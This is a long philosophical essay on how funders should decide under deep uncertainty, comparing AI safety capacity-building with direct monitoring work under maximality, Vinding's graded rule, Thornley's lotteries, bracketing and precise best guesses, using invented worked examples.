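Flexible resources have option value, meaning that their owner gains from being able to decide later, like the funder who did better by leaving a choice between two AI policies to a better-informed successor. This is one way to understand Vinding's claim that unawareness favours flexible resources. Their owner doesn't need to know what the next important discovery will be about, only that there will probably be one. If it reveals a flaw in one project, unspent money can go to another. But waiting gains nothing if people discover the flaw only after the money has to be spent, so unawareness favours flexible resources to the extent that it will end before then.

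The record of past reversals gives some reason to think that part of it will. They mostly affected specific large-scale plans, and Vinding points out that people found the relevant considerations through research, often with fairly modest effort. The questions are also young and neglected. Vinding lists several that more research could help answer, such as what to believe about the effects of our actions, how to represent those beliefs, how to choose when they conflict, and which interventions nobody has thought of yet. AI systems may soon help with all of these. Earlier insights are also worth more, because each one can inform every later decision, including irreversible ones.

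DiGiovanni could read the same record less hopefully. A research programme that keeps finding reasons to reverse its advice is productive, but those findings are also evidence that its current advice is unreliable. Both readings support more research, but they differ on whether it will ever produce advice good enough to act on.

### How saving and reflection could backfire

DiGiovanni accepts that low-footprint work could help our successors find better interventions or carry them out better, but sees ways for it to do harm. Suppose someone puts money they would have spent on themselves into a fund for future altruistic opportunities. Others may follow this example with money they would have given to urgent work. That work might have been extremely valuable, even if nobody could have shown that it was robustly good.

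A donor can avoid much of this by telling nobody about the fund. If the money would otherwise have gone on holidays, the fund takes nothing from urgent work, and if nobody copies the donor, it doesn't reduce anyone else's donations either. Spending less on holidays still has effects, which are no easier to trace than those of any other private purchase, but there is little reason to expect harm rather than benefit.

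A large funder cannot save unnoticed. If Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team saved its whole budget for two years, organisations would close, their staff would leave for other industries, and smaller donors would wonder what the funder knew. For a funder this large, saving could have a larger footprint than continuing to give. Whether saving is low-footprint therefore depends on what other people were relying on the money for.

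In DiGiovanni's second example, someone spends some free time looking for interventions that are robust to unawareness instead of thinking about virtue ethics. This makes certain strategies more prominent in their mind, and they later attempt one that turns out worse than what they would have done by default. DiGiovanni expects readers to find such side effects trivial, and thinks this is because we give too much weight to the consequences we intend.

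The example describes a real risk, since people become attached to plans they have spent a long time on. It is less clear why we should expect the risk to be as large as the benefit. People who study medicine sometimes pick up false ideas from it too, yet we still trust them more about illness. DiGiovanni's view is that medicine is different because doctors can find out when their patients get worse.

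### A safe plan and the plan it replaces

DiGiovanni has a further objection, which applies even if reflection has no side effects and the person's values never change. Suppose that at "crunch time", when the most important decisions come, you would by default carry out a bold plan that is neither robustly good nor robustly bad. If you spend the years before then thinking, you will find a different plan that is robustly better than doing nothing. But the new plan may not be robustly better than the bold one, which you would have carried out without the extra thinking.

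In an invented example, the bold plan is worth 8 if it works and −4 if it backfires. The safe plan is worth 2 if the bold plan would have worked and 1 if it would have backfired. The evidence is consistent with any probability from 20% to 80% that the bold plan works. The table gives the expected values at the two extremes.

| What you do at crunch time | 20% chance that the bold plan works | 80% chance that it works |
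|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Bold plan | −1.6 | 5.6 |
| Safe plan | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Find out whether the bold plan works, then choose | 2.4 | 6.6 |

The safe plan is better than doing nothing in both columns. It scores 2.8 more than the bold plan in the first column and 3.8 less in the second. Neither plan is better in both columns, so under maximality you have no reason to prefer the years of thinking that lead to the safe plan.

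This is correct as far as it goes, but it depends on what you would otherwise have done and on what the thinking achieves. If the alternative was doing nothing at crunch time, the thinking is clearly worthwhile, because the safe plan is better than nothing whichever probabilities you use. In the example, you find a less risky option but don't learn whether the bold plan works. If you did learn that, as in the last row, you would do better than with the bold plan in both columns, by 4 and by 1. Research that establishes whether a plan works can therefore be robustly better than going ahead with the plan, while research that only finds safer plans may not be. The advantage of 1 is small, though, and a side effect that did more harm than that would outweigh it.

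### Whether learning should be an exception

In the August 2026 discussion thread, one participant argued that cluelessness can't extend to everything. If we could in principle stop being clueless about some class of strategies, we should at least sometimes be justified in taking the steps that would get us there. The participant wrote that it would be strange if trying to end our ignorance were no better justified than acting at random. Agents with almost any goal benefit from learning, staying alive and gathering resources, and it isn't obvious why people who want to help everyone impartially should be an exception.

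The participant conceded that the matter is less simple than it first looked. Learning takes time and money, and people who reason with sets of probabilities can become less certain by learning something, which philosophers call dilation. For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, so the chance of heads is 50%. The chance that a sealed box contains a ball could be anything from 10% to 90%. A friend who has seen both tells you that the coin shows heads if and only if the box has a ball in it. Heads is now as likely as the ball, so its probability could also be anything from 10% to 90%. The range would be the same if the friend had told you that the coin shows heads if and only if the box is empty.

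Before hearing the friend's report, you should have accepted a bet that pays £12 on heads and costs £10 on tails, since its expected value is £1. Afterwards, its expected value lies between −£7.80 and £9.80, and maximality no longer favours taking it. Some people who use sets of probabilities would even pay not to hear the report. Cases like this show that learning doesn't always help someone who reasons this way, but not that it usually makes things worse. Someone who foresaw the problem could also decide in advance to take the bet whatever the friend said.

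dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tests a related argument with simulated agents. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results and endorses the argument. In the first simulation, agents choose 500 times among ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth nothing. One agent takes up a project only if it is better than the safe option under all its admissible beliefs. In 300 runs it never acted, so it never learned anything that could have changed its mind. Another agent has the same beliefs but picks at random among the options it cannot rank. It earned about 670 units on average, level with the 661 of an agent that used precise probabilities.

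In the second simulation, the agents chose only once and never saw any results, and acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. Work on near-term questions, such as whether a monitoring tool catches a misbehaving model, looks more like the first simulation, while estimating the value of the very long-run future looks more like the second.

The third simulation compares staying in a familiar field, which is worth 1 unit a year, with trying an unfamiliar one. If the new field turns out well, it is worth 2 units a year from then on. If it turns out badly, the agent loses 50 units once and returns to the familiar field. With *T* years left, trying the new field therefore gains about *T* units in the good case and loses about 50 in the bad one, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the good case is above roughly 50/(50 + *T*). The threshold is 84% with ten years left, 34% with a hundred,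 and 9% with five hundred. An agent who thinks the chance is somewhere between 15% and 90% should explore if five hundred years remain, because even 15% is above the threshold.

dan.pandori infers that even people who cannot rank single acts can often rank policies, and that exploring and then adapting is better than never engaging. DiGiovanni made three replies. The 2025 series never recommended inaction, since people can still choose on other grounds. Becoming aware of some new considerations is also much easier than becoming aware of all those that could reverse the verdict, and the argument needs the second. And we don't know *T*. If there could be as few as ten years left, then at a 15% chance of success exploring loses about 41 units, and the two policies are incomparable again.

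The last reply is especially relevant to AI safety, where a lock-in event may leave very little time. The second reply is strongest for questions about the value of the whole future. Someone who already thinks it would be bad for AI systems to take control could make better decisions just by learning more about which safety techniques work, without discovering everything that could matter.

### Whether savers and researchers will still care

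Saving and learning also work only if the future self wants roughly what the present one wants. DiGiovanni warns against "thinking of our future selves as perfectly coherent extensions of our current selves". Vinding agrees that people change, but replies that a reasonably high degree of continuity is enough. Psychology offers decent evidence on how much continuity to expect, and estimating it doesn't require forecasting the far future.

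Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed the same adults for three years and Vecchione and colleagues (2016) for eight, while Smallenbroek and colleagues (2023) used two long-running German surveys to do the same. Vinding concludes from this literature that core values have substantial rank-order stability, which means that people who care about something more than others do usually still do later. These values include benevolence (care for people close to one) and universalism (concern for everyone), which both tend to become somewhat stronger with age.

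Even when rank order is fairly stable, people at the extremes can change a good deal, and committed altruists are at an extreme. Suppose the correlation between people's concern for others now and in ten years is 0.7 (an invented figure). Someone two standard deviations above average now would be expected to be 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above it in ten years. If concern for others follows a bell curve, they would move from about the top 2% to the top 8%. Some of that apparent drop would come from errors in the first measurement. Most people in this position would still care much more than average, which may be enough continuity for the argument to hold.

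Vinding also mentions people who kept up their commitment for decades. The philosopher Peter Singer has written about donating and animal suffering for more than fifty years, and Abdul Sattar Edhi spent sixty-five years building a network of orphanages and shelters in Pakistan. These cases show that lasting commitment is possible, but not how common it is, because we remember such people for not giving up. As Vinding suggests, someone's own record is better evidence of whether they will keep going. A person who has given a tenth of their income for fifteen years will probably still be giving three years from now.

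Values could also improve. Matsumoto and colleagues (2016) found that older adults behaved more generously than younger ones in five economic games, although comparisons between age groups can't fully separate the effect of aging from differences between generations. Vinding argues that few of us have the best values we could have, so a future self exactly like the present one may not be ideal.

This evidence is reassuring about a private saver who may need to wait only a few years, but less so about a selective network, whose members may take jobs with strong incentives of their own. It also doesn't address the worry about reflection, which is that someone can care as much as ever about other people and still choose a worse plan because they have thought about it too often.

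### How long there is to wait

Saved money and private knowledge are useful against a lock-in event only if someone uses them before it happens. The latest forecasts leave little time for that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human ones working without AI. A few months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier mainly because the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly with the help of AI.

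In 2014, Paul Christiano argued for investing until a good opportunity came. He now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, the podcaster Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. Others expect a longer wait. In a discussion described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

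None of these forecasts is about lock-in. Very capable AI might exist for years before anything became permanent, and some features of the future might never be locked in. But planning on a long gap would be risky, because the people and institutions that now decide how to use a fund might lose their influence well before lock-in.

The trade-off between knowledge and delay can be worked out for the funder choosing between two AI policies, one worth +100 and the other −100. Each year of research closes a fifth of the gap between the funder's current knowledge and certainty, so the chance of choosing correctly rises from 50% to 60% after one year, 68% after two, and so on. Each year also brings a probability *h* that a lock-in event settles the matter. The expected value of waiting *t* years and then choosing is:

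V(*t*) = 100 × (1 − *h*)ᵗ × (1 − 0.8ᵗ)

The first bracket is the chance that the decision is still open, and the second is the value of the funder's knowledge by then. If lock-in happened as soon as very capable AI arrived, *h* = 30% would give about a 50% chance of lock-in within two years, close to Kokotajlo's view. With *h* = 5%, the chance would reach 50% around 2040, as in Erdil's forecast for full automation.

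| Years of waiting | Chance of choosing correctly | Value if *h* = 30% | Value if *h* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 14 | 19 |
| 2 | 68% | 18 | 32 |
| 4 | 80% | 14 | 48 |
| 8 | 92% | 5 | 55 |
| 12 | 97% | 1 | 50 |

The funder should wait about two years on the fast view and seven or eight on the slow one, where the best wait is worth three times as much. Erdil's 20% before 2029 implies a risk of about 10% a year in the near future, which would make five years the best wait. A funder who already knows something should stop waiting sooner. With *h* = 30%, a funder should act at once if they have at least a 66% chance of choosing correctly, and with *h* = 5% that threshold rises to about 90%.

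Suppose the funder can rule out neither view. Waiting eight years is better than waiting two on the slow view and worse on the fast one, so the two are incomparable. But waiting two years is better than choosing now on both views. In this model, a short delay for research is therefore robustly good but a long one is not, which partly answers DiGiovanni's point that we don't know how much time is left. The result assumes that research improves the funder's choice by that much and that waiting has no side effects. If the question were how good it would be for humans to settle space, two years of research might improve the odds of choosing correctly from 50% to only 51%. Waiting would then be worth about 1 on the fast view, and a small side effect could outweigh it.

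Another participant in the August discussion pointed out that waiting can also make work cheaper. Thanks to AI, some software projects that needed large teams a few years ago now need very few people. This is a reason for a donor to wait only if the progress would happen anyway. If later savings depend on today's expensive work, someone has to pay for that work now. People the money could have helped may also suffer or die during the delay. Vinding thinks deep uncertainty tentatively favours saving and learning, since a great opportunity is worth little to someone who doesn't know how to use it, but allows that the most urgent opportunity might be a form of capacity-building that won't be available later.

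Resources also differ in how quickly people can use them. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* asked Bergal whether short timelines favour direct work. She answered that they count against programmes for much younger people, such as secondary-school pupils, but that most capacity-building still looks very good on very short timelines because newcomers often become useful within a year.

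If she is right, trained people can start work almost immediately, while money that has to pay for recruiting and training takes up to a year longer to have an effect. In the example, an extra year's delay would reduce the value of a two-year wait from 18 to 12 on the fast view, but the value of an eight-year wait only from 55 to 52 on the slow view. The case for having people ready in advance is therefore stronger when there is less time, although recruiting them is the high-footprint kind of capacity-building. Savings would keep more of their value if AI systems became good enough to do the research themselves, because a funder could then buy a great deal of work within days.

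## How capacity-building compares with direct work under different decision rules

A funder with one grant to give still has to choose between training people for AI safety and funding direct safety work. Suppose the grant could support either a training programme for thirty graduates or a team building a tool that monitors AI systems for bad behaviour. The table gives invented expected values for both options under three admissible distributions, with doing nothing set at zero.

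| Option | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training programme | −40 | 60 | 20 |
| Monitoring project | 50 | −60 | 10 |

Someone with the beliefs in *p*₁ expects the tool to work but several graduates to speed up AI development. Someone with *p*₂ expects the tool to make companies complacent, and the graduates to notice and warn people. Someone with *p*₃ expects both grants to do a moderate amount of good. Across these three sets of beliefs, the programme's expected value ranges from −40 to 60, and the project's from −60 to 50.

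### No ranking under maximality

Under maximality, the funder can rank one option above another only if it does better under every admissible distribution. The programme does 90 units worse than the project under *p*₁, but 120 better under *p*₂ and 10 better under *p*₃, so the funder cannot rank them. The funder also cannot rank either grant against doing nothing, because each does harm under one distribution and good under the others.

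If DiGiovanni's objection succeeds, it removes the impartial case for the training programme but doesn't create one for the monitoring project. A funder who moved money from training to monitoring because training has unpredictable side effects would be applying the objection to only one of the two grants.

The ranges alone don't rule out a ranking. If the graduates would instead do much the same research as the monitoring team, the two grants would do well or badly together.

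| Option | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | *q*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training programme | −40 | 60 | 20 |
| Monitoring project | −60 | 50 | 10 |

Each grant has the same range as before, but the programme now leads by 20, 10 and 10 units, so it ranks above the project under maximality. This depends on the programme losing less than the project when safety research backfires, perhaps because some graduates notice the problem and stop instead of doing more of the same research.

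*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares six rules, including maximality and Γ-maximin ("gamma-maximin"). Under Γ-maximin, the funder chooses the option with the best worst case, which is to do nothing. If the money had to be spent, the funder would choose the programme, because its worst case is −40 and the project's is −60. Under Γ-maximax, the funder chooses the option with the highest best case, which is the programme, at 60 compared with the project's 50. A very cautious funder and a very optimistic one could both prefer the programme to the project, but only because its invented range is higher at both ends.

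### Vinding's objections to maximality

Vinding thinks maximality gives a single distribution too much influence. If a thousand admissible distributions put the programme far ahead of the project and one put it very slightly behind, maximality would leave the two unranked, just as it would if the distributions were evenly split. In Vinding's own example, a group of beings face torture for the rest of their lives. Someone can do nothing or take an action whose expected effect ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Maximality permits doing nothing, and Γ-maximin requires doing nothing.

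Under maximality, a tiny update can also change the verdict. Suppose an action's expected value ranges from −0.001 to 1,000,000, and a trivial piece of evidence raises the lower end to 0.001. The action goes from unranked to better than doing nothing, although all the much stronger evidence in its favour had made no difference. DiGiovanni and Clifton both accept that the ends of such ranges are vague, so the verdict may depend on where someone happened to set them. Vinding adds that an action could be clearly better over fifty years and unranked over fifty-one, because looking slightly further ahead slightly widens the range.

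A commenter defended maximality by arguing that each distribution in the set is one way of filling in what the evidence leaves open. On this view, we should already have left out any distribution that was less plausible than another, so it means nothing to say that most of the set favours the programme. The commenter also suggested that our reaction to the torture case comes from ordinary moral reasons against cruelty, which don't depend on adding up all the consequences. Vinding replied that plausibility fades gradually, with no sharp line between distributions that belong in the set and those that don't.

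Vinding is right that a distribution that barely qualifies for the set should not count as much as one near its centre. But this helps the funder only if the distribution that blocks the ranking is an outlier. In the first table it isn't, because *p*₁ puts the programme 90 units behind for the ordinary reason that some graduates may speed up AI. An argument about decision rules cannot make *p*₁ less plausible, though the evidence on where graduates work could.

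### Vinding's graded rule

Instead of asking only whether one option is better, Vinding proposes asking to what degree it is better. If one option leads under every distribution, it is fully better, as under maximality. If neither does, Vinding's example of a graded rule compares the midpoints of their ranges:

degree to which A is better than B = (*M*ₐ − *M*ᵦ) / (*h*ₐ + *h*ᵦ)

Here *M* is the midpoint of an option's range and *h* is half its width. The programme's range of −40 to 60 has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 50. The project's range of −60 to 50 has a midpoint of −5 and a half-width of 55. The score is therefore (10 + 5) / (50 + 55) = 15/105, or about 0.14 in favour of the programme.

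A score of 1 would mean that the programme was fully better, and a score of −1 would mean that the project was. Two options with ranges of −1 to 100 and −100 to 1 would score 0.98, so the programme's score of 0.14 against the project is a weak preference. Compared with doing nothing, the programme scores 10/50 = 0.2 and the project scores −5/55, or about −0.09. Vinding suggests that the strength of a preference can help people decide how much to put into the favoured option and how much into finding out more. A funder with a score of 0.14 might give the programme a small grant and pay someone to track its graduates.

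Vinding chooses the midpoint because any other point would lean towards optimism or pessimism. If the truth lies within the range, the midpoint is also the only value guaranteed to be within half the range of it. Vinding doesn't insist on this formula, and thinks the case against maximality holds even if someone finds a better graded rule.

### How a shared background can reverse the graded ranking

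Clifton, who judged the competition, pointed out that adding the same thing to both options can reverse Vinding's ranking. Suppose, for example, that a foreign government is about to make a decision that neither grant can influence, and that the decision's expected value is 100 under *p*₁, 0 under *p*₂ and −100 under *p*₃. The next table shows both grants with these values added.

| Option | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | Midpoint of range |
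|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training programme plus decision | 60 | 60 | −80 | −10 |
| Monitoring project plus decision | 150 | −60 | −90 | 30 |

The difference between the programme and the project in each column has not changed, but the score is now (−10 − 30) / (70 + 120), or about −0.21, so the rule favours the project. In the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, Clifton calls this kind of failure "pretty bad" for a rule meant to track which action has better consequences.

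Vinding replied that the reversal might be legitimate, since the rule compares expectations about the total outcome, and a shared background can affect those expectations differently. Vinding also noted that such reversals occur only where maximality gives no ranking, and that maximality has worse implications. But the reversals are a serious problem for a funder who cares about the whole future, because nearly everything of value is background to a single grant. The ranking could then depend mostly on which distributions make the rest of the world look best and worst. Measuring each grant against doing nothing, as the first table does, removes this background, but nothing in the graded rule justifies that choice of baseline.

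Clifton would instead look at a rule that uses the lead in each column. In the first table the programme's leads are −90, 120 and 10. Their range has a midpoint of 15 and a half-width of 105, so the ratio is again 0.14. The foreign government's decision no longer matters, since it adds the same amount to both grants. But this rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose three grants have values of (1, 1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 0) under three distributions. The first grant's leads over the second are 2, −1 and −1, with a midpoint of 0.5, so the first is better. By the same calculation, the second is better than the third and the third is better than the first. Clifton isn't sure that a graded preference has to avoid such circles.

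### Vague end points

The graded rule also requires rough estimates of where the ranges end. If the programme's worst expected value were −80 instead of −40, its midpoint would fall from 10 to −10, and the score would be −5/125, or −0.04, which favours the project. The two grants tie when the programme's worst value is −70. Nobody can say confidently that the harm a training programme might do is nearer to −40 than to −80, especially when one graduate could found an AI company.

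DiGiovanni makes the same point about strategies in general. DiGiovanni sees no reason to treat either end of the range as further from zero than the other once we account for what we haven't thought of. Clifton agrees that the boundaries are "hopelessly fuzzy" in practice. Mogensen, the third judge, was unsure what a graded answer would mean, since whether to prefer one option to another seems to be a yes-or-no question.

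Vinding accepts that a score close to zero may be too vague to use, but argues that far fewer comparisons would be unclear than under maximality. Vinding thinks the arguments for the best-supported strategies are stronger than the arguments against them. Comparing a well-supported strategy with one that looks terrible should be even easier, because the difference between them is larger but the vagueness is not necessarily greater.

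This is plausible when the options differ sharply. Even with very vague ranges, someone could reasonably prefer paying for private research to paying for an advertising campaign about how to build dangerous AI. But the programme and the project each have reasonable arguments for and against them, and the programme's lead disappears if the estimate of its worst case moves by 30 units. When the choice is this close, the graded rule mainly shows the funder which estimate to improve.

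### Third options and lotteries

*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley 2026), the essay that won the competition, tries to make progress without giving up sets of probabilities. It describes a claim so uncertain that its probability could be below 1% or above 99%. We can bet that the claim is true, bet that it is false, or save one life for certain. A correct bet saves 100 lives. Neither bet is better than saving one life under every distribution. If the claim's probability is below 1%, for example, betting that it is true saves less than one life in expectation. So maximality permits saving one life.

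Yet saving one life is never the best option, because under every distribution at least one of the bets saves 50 lives or more in expectation. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets saves 50 lives in expectation however likely the claim is, so it is better than saving one life under every distribution. Thornley relies on the general result that, given fairly standard assumptions, if an option is not best or tied for best under any admissible distribution, some lottery over the other options is better under all of them. Even maximality therefore favours the lottery over that option once the lottery is available.

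*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes a related rule, E-admissibility, which accepts an option only if it is best or tied for best under at least one distribution. This is stricter than maximality, which accepts any option that no single rival beats under every distribution. Under Thornley's own rule, it is wrong to choose an option that is not best under any distribution, and permissible to choose one that is the sole best under some distribution. Thornley concludes that people who are clueless should pick one of their admissible distributions and maximise expected value under it.

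In the first table, doing nothing is not the best option under any distribution, since the project is worth 50 under *p*₁ and the programme is worth more than zero under the other two. A lottery that gives the programme a 52% chance of the grant and the project a 48% chance is worth 3.2, 2.4 and 15.2 under the three distributions. The lottery is therefore better than doing nothing under all three, although neither grant is on its own. The programme and the project are each best under at least one distribution, so Thornley's rule lets the funder choose either.

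This works because each grant does well when the other does badly. If the grants share their unknown effects, as in the second table, both do harm under *q*₁, so no lottery between them can beat doing nothing in that case. Doing nothing then becomes permissible, while the project is never best and so is ruled out.

### How much support this gives

Clifton praised the argument but wasn't much persuaded by it, because being best under one admissible distribution is "a very thin form of support". The same action may look terrible under another. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution, while leaving and campaigning for a pause might be best under another. Clifton would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views. In the first table, the programme is best under *p*₂ but the worst of the three options under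 *p*₁. A funder who had promised the money to someone else would hardly be justified in breaking the promise because the programme is best under *p*₂.

Clifton also doubted that anyone has to prefer a lottery. A funder might prefer a lottery between the programme and the project to doing nothing but, if the programme were drawn, no longer prefer funding it to doing nothing. Thornley replied that the rule never requires anyone to choose a lottery and uses lotteries only to rule out bad options. A funder can also avoid the problem by giving 52% of the money to the programme and 48% to the project. If each grant's effects are proportional to its size, this split has the same expected values as the lottery, and there is no draw after which the funder might reconsider.

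It is also hard to tell which real options are nowhere best. Thornley first proposed comparing an option with close variants. It seems unlikely that careful reflection could lead someone to rank a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation above both a $4.99 and a $5.01 donation, so Thornley concluded that the $5 donation was nowhere best. A commenter objected that the donation could still be joint best even if it is never the sole best option, and Thornley conceded that the test doesn't work. One would instead have to ask whether reflection could lead someone to judge the donation at least joint best among all their options, which is much harder to answer.

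The funder has the same difficulty with real grants. The programme is the best of three options under *p*₂, but a real list would also include programmes with more graduates or different mentors, and many other projects. Thornley's rule gives the funder a reason to look for hedges and discard options that are never best. It is much less clear whether the funder should discard this training programme.

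### Bracketing

Bracketing means choosing by the effects we can assess and setting aside those we can't judge to be good or bad on balance. Some funders already reason roughly this way. Clifton's *Bracketing cluelessness*, an informal account of bracketing, quotes Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Berger is sympathetic to the view that most ethical value lies in the far future, but finds it plausible that our ability to reason about and influence it is "quite limited". Clifton observes that this can't fully justify near-term work, because we can't trace that work's long-run effects either.

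*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea. In its example, a donor can pay for bed nets, worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die of malaria, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future people lose 100 if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys nets, because saving lives may increase the population.

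Granting the wish is therefore worth 6 in total, while the nets are worth between −60 and 15, so maximality doesn't rank them. Bracketing sets aside the future people, since nobody can tell which donation is better for them. For the two children, the nets are worth 10 and the wish 1, so under bracketing the donor should buy nets.

On this view, the funder might do better to support neither AI safety grant. Suppose bed nets for the same money are worth 2 to people alive now, and nobody can assess the balance of their effects on later people. If the two safety grants affect only later people, the funder should set aside all effects on later people and buy nets. A funder choosing between the programme and the project would compare only small, fairly certain benefits, such as what each grant pays the people who work on it.

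Kollin and colleagues expect work on lock-in events in general to lose this way, because nobody can tell whether it will backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for example, could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

### AI risk to people alive now

A commenter on Clifton's post objected that AI safety work has near-term benefits too, because AI might soon kill the people who receive the bed nets. The risk reduction that *The Case for Strong Longtermism* assumes gives a rough estimate of these benefits. If a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, $100 of AI safety spending would save 0.008 lives, about a third as many as $100 spent on bed nets.

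But that estimate puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at only 0.1%. If the same spending prevented the same share of catastrophes, AI safety would save more lives per dollar than bed nets if that chance were above about 0.3%. At 10%, it would save 0.8 lives per $100, or 32 times as many as the nets. So bracketing doesn't necessarily favour near-term charities over AI safety, even though AI safety is usually a cause for people who care about the far future.

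Someone replied to the commenter that we would first have to show that a particular project lowers the risk in expectation. They were sceptical about this, and also doubted that AI work could beat the best animal welfare projects on near-term effects alone. The first doubt matters more to the funder, because if nobody can tell whether the monitoring tool makes people alive today safer, the number of people at risk isn't a reason to fund it.

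### The dispute over what to bracket

Bracketing requires a way of dividing up effects, and different divisions can give different answers. Dividing them by person is an obvious choice, but Mogensen points out in Aldred and Tremlett's report that our actions also change who will be born. Suppose a particular girl will exist in the next century only if the donor grants the wish, and would have a good life. If it is good for her to exist, buying the nets is clearly worse for her, and we can no longer set her aside. Other future people will exist only if the donor buys the nets. DiGiovanni expects buying the nets to be good for some far-future people and bad for others, with no way to tell how the two groups balance. Bracketing then gives no answer.

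Bracketing could instead leave out regions of space and time rather than people. The donor could then set aside the whole next century, because the total effect on it might be good or bad. Clifton says neither option is great. Effects within the near term can also conflict. Saving human lives may lead to more factory farming, and eating less meat may leave more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may be bad. Someone who can assess both effects has to count both, while someone who cannot may find that bracketing recommends different actions depending on which animals they leave out.

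People who agree on whom to count can still disagree about when to disregard someone. The next table shows what each option is worth to three people when the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A if it rains | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A if it stays dry | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B if it rains | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B if it stays dry | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

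"Bottom-up" bracketing considers each person separately. Ben is better off with A if it rains and with B if it doesn't, so the rule sets him aside, and it sets Cat aside for the same reason. That leaves only Ann, who is better off with A, so the rule picks A even though B has the higher total whatever the weather. "Top-down" bracketing uses the largest groups for which it is clear which option is better. Here that group is all three people, so it picks B.

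Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. Impartial Partially, a pseudonymous writer whose essay tied for second place in the competition, defends the bottom-up version, arguing that our reasons to help come from individual people rather than totals. The choice would matter if the two safety grants shared their unknown effects, as in the second table. The top-down version would favour the programme, which has the overall lead over the project, but the bottom-up version might not if nobody could tell which grant was better for any particular person.

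Bracketing can rank options in a circle too, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how it should handle a series of decisions. The lack of such an account is a particular problem for capacity-building, since much of its value depends on learning now and acting later. One commenter worried that people who bracket would never learn about the subjects they set aside. Another replied that they could still value information if it would help people who were not at risk from the project that produced it. Clifton is not fully convinced by bracketing, but thinks it may be among the best theories available to people who accept both impartial ethics and cluelessness.

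### Precise best guesses

Many funders make a best guess. Examples include Greaves and MacAskill's figures for lives saved per $100 and, less formally, Bergal's comparison of her team's past grants with technical safety grants.

In the first table, a funder who gives the three distributions equal weight values the programme at 13.3 and the project at 0, and so supports the programme. A funder who puts half the weight on *p*₁ and a quarter on each of the others values the programme at 0 and the project at 12.5, and so supports the project. A shared background does not affect the choice, because the foreign government's decision would add the same amount to the value of both grants, whatever the weights.

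The objection to this method is again that the weights are arbitrary, which DiGiovanni distinguishes from mere discomfort at naming a number. Some defenders answer that we have to choose something anyway. DiGiovanni accepts that, but points out that having to choose doesn't give the funder an impartial reason to choose the programme. Others say precise estimates lead to better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni replies that they usually judge which decisions are better by a standard that already assumes precise estimates.

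The philosopher Adam Elga offers a more direct argument in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 10% to 80%. One bet costs you $10 if it rains and pays you $15 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range, so many rules for imprecise probabilities allow you to refuse both. But taking both would earn you $5 whatever the weather, and Elga thinks a perfectly rational person who wanted money could not refuse both.

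Our funder could make a similar mistake. If the funder could afford both the programme and the project, the pair would be worth 10, 0 and 30 under the three distributions. A funder who considered them one at a time and refused both would give up a possible gain for no reason. This is a strong argument against considering them in isolation, but it doesn't show that the funder needs precise probabilities, because the funder could see without them that the pair is never worse than doing nothing. DiGiovanni makes a related reply to arguments that people with incomplete preferences will lose money through a series of trades. Those arguments assume that each choice should depend only on what is still ahead, and DiGiovanni finds that assumption much less plausible than the premises it is meant to defeat.

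West's essay suggests another defence. If a best guess is the result of someone's thinking so far, it can differ from what an ideal reasoner would believe without being arbitrary. This seems right for a funder who has studied the alumni data and given less weight to *p*₁ as a result. The defence is weaker for estimates that evidence hardly changes, such as those of whether humans or AI systems would make better use of distant galaxies.

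Best guesses therefore seem more arbitrary in some cases than in others. Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) explores this by starting with a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, then gradually adding uncertainty and ways a choice could backfire. Buhler asks where a justified preference becomes arbitrary, and whether that always happens before the examples resemble real decisions. For the funder, the answer may depend on whether the goal is to prevent an AI takeover in the next ten years or to make the whole future better.

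### What each rule recommends

The verdicts below are for the first table, in which the two grants have different side effects. For each verdict, the last column gives the assumption made about side effects the grants might share.

| Rule | Verdict | Assumption about shared side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No ranking between the programme, the project and doing nothing | The grants share too few side effects for either to lead everywhere. If they did well or badly together, as in the second table, the programme would rank above the project. |
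| Γ-maximin (best worst case) | Do nothing, or the programme if the money must be spent | None, because the rule looks only at the worst value of each option. |
| Γ-maximax (best best case) | The programme | None, because the rule looks only at the best value of each option. |
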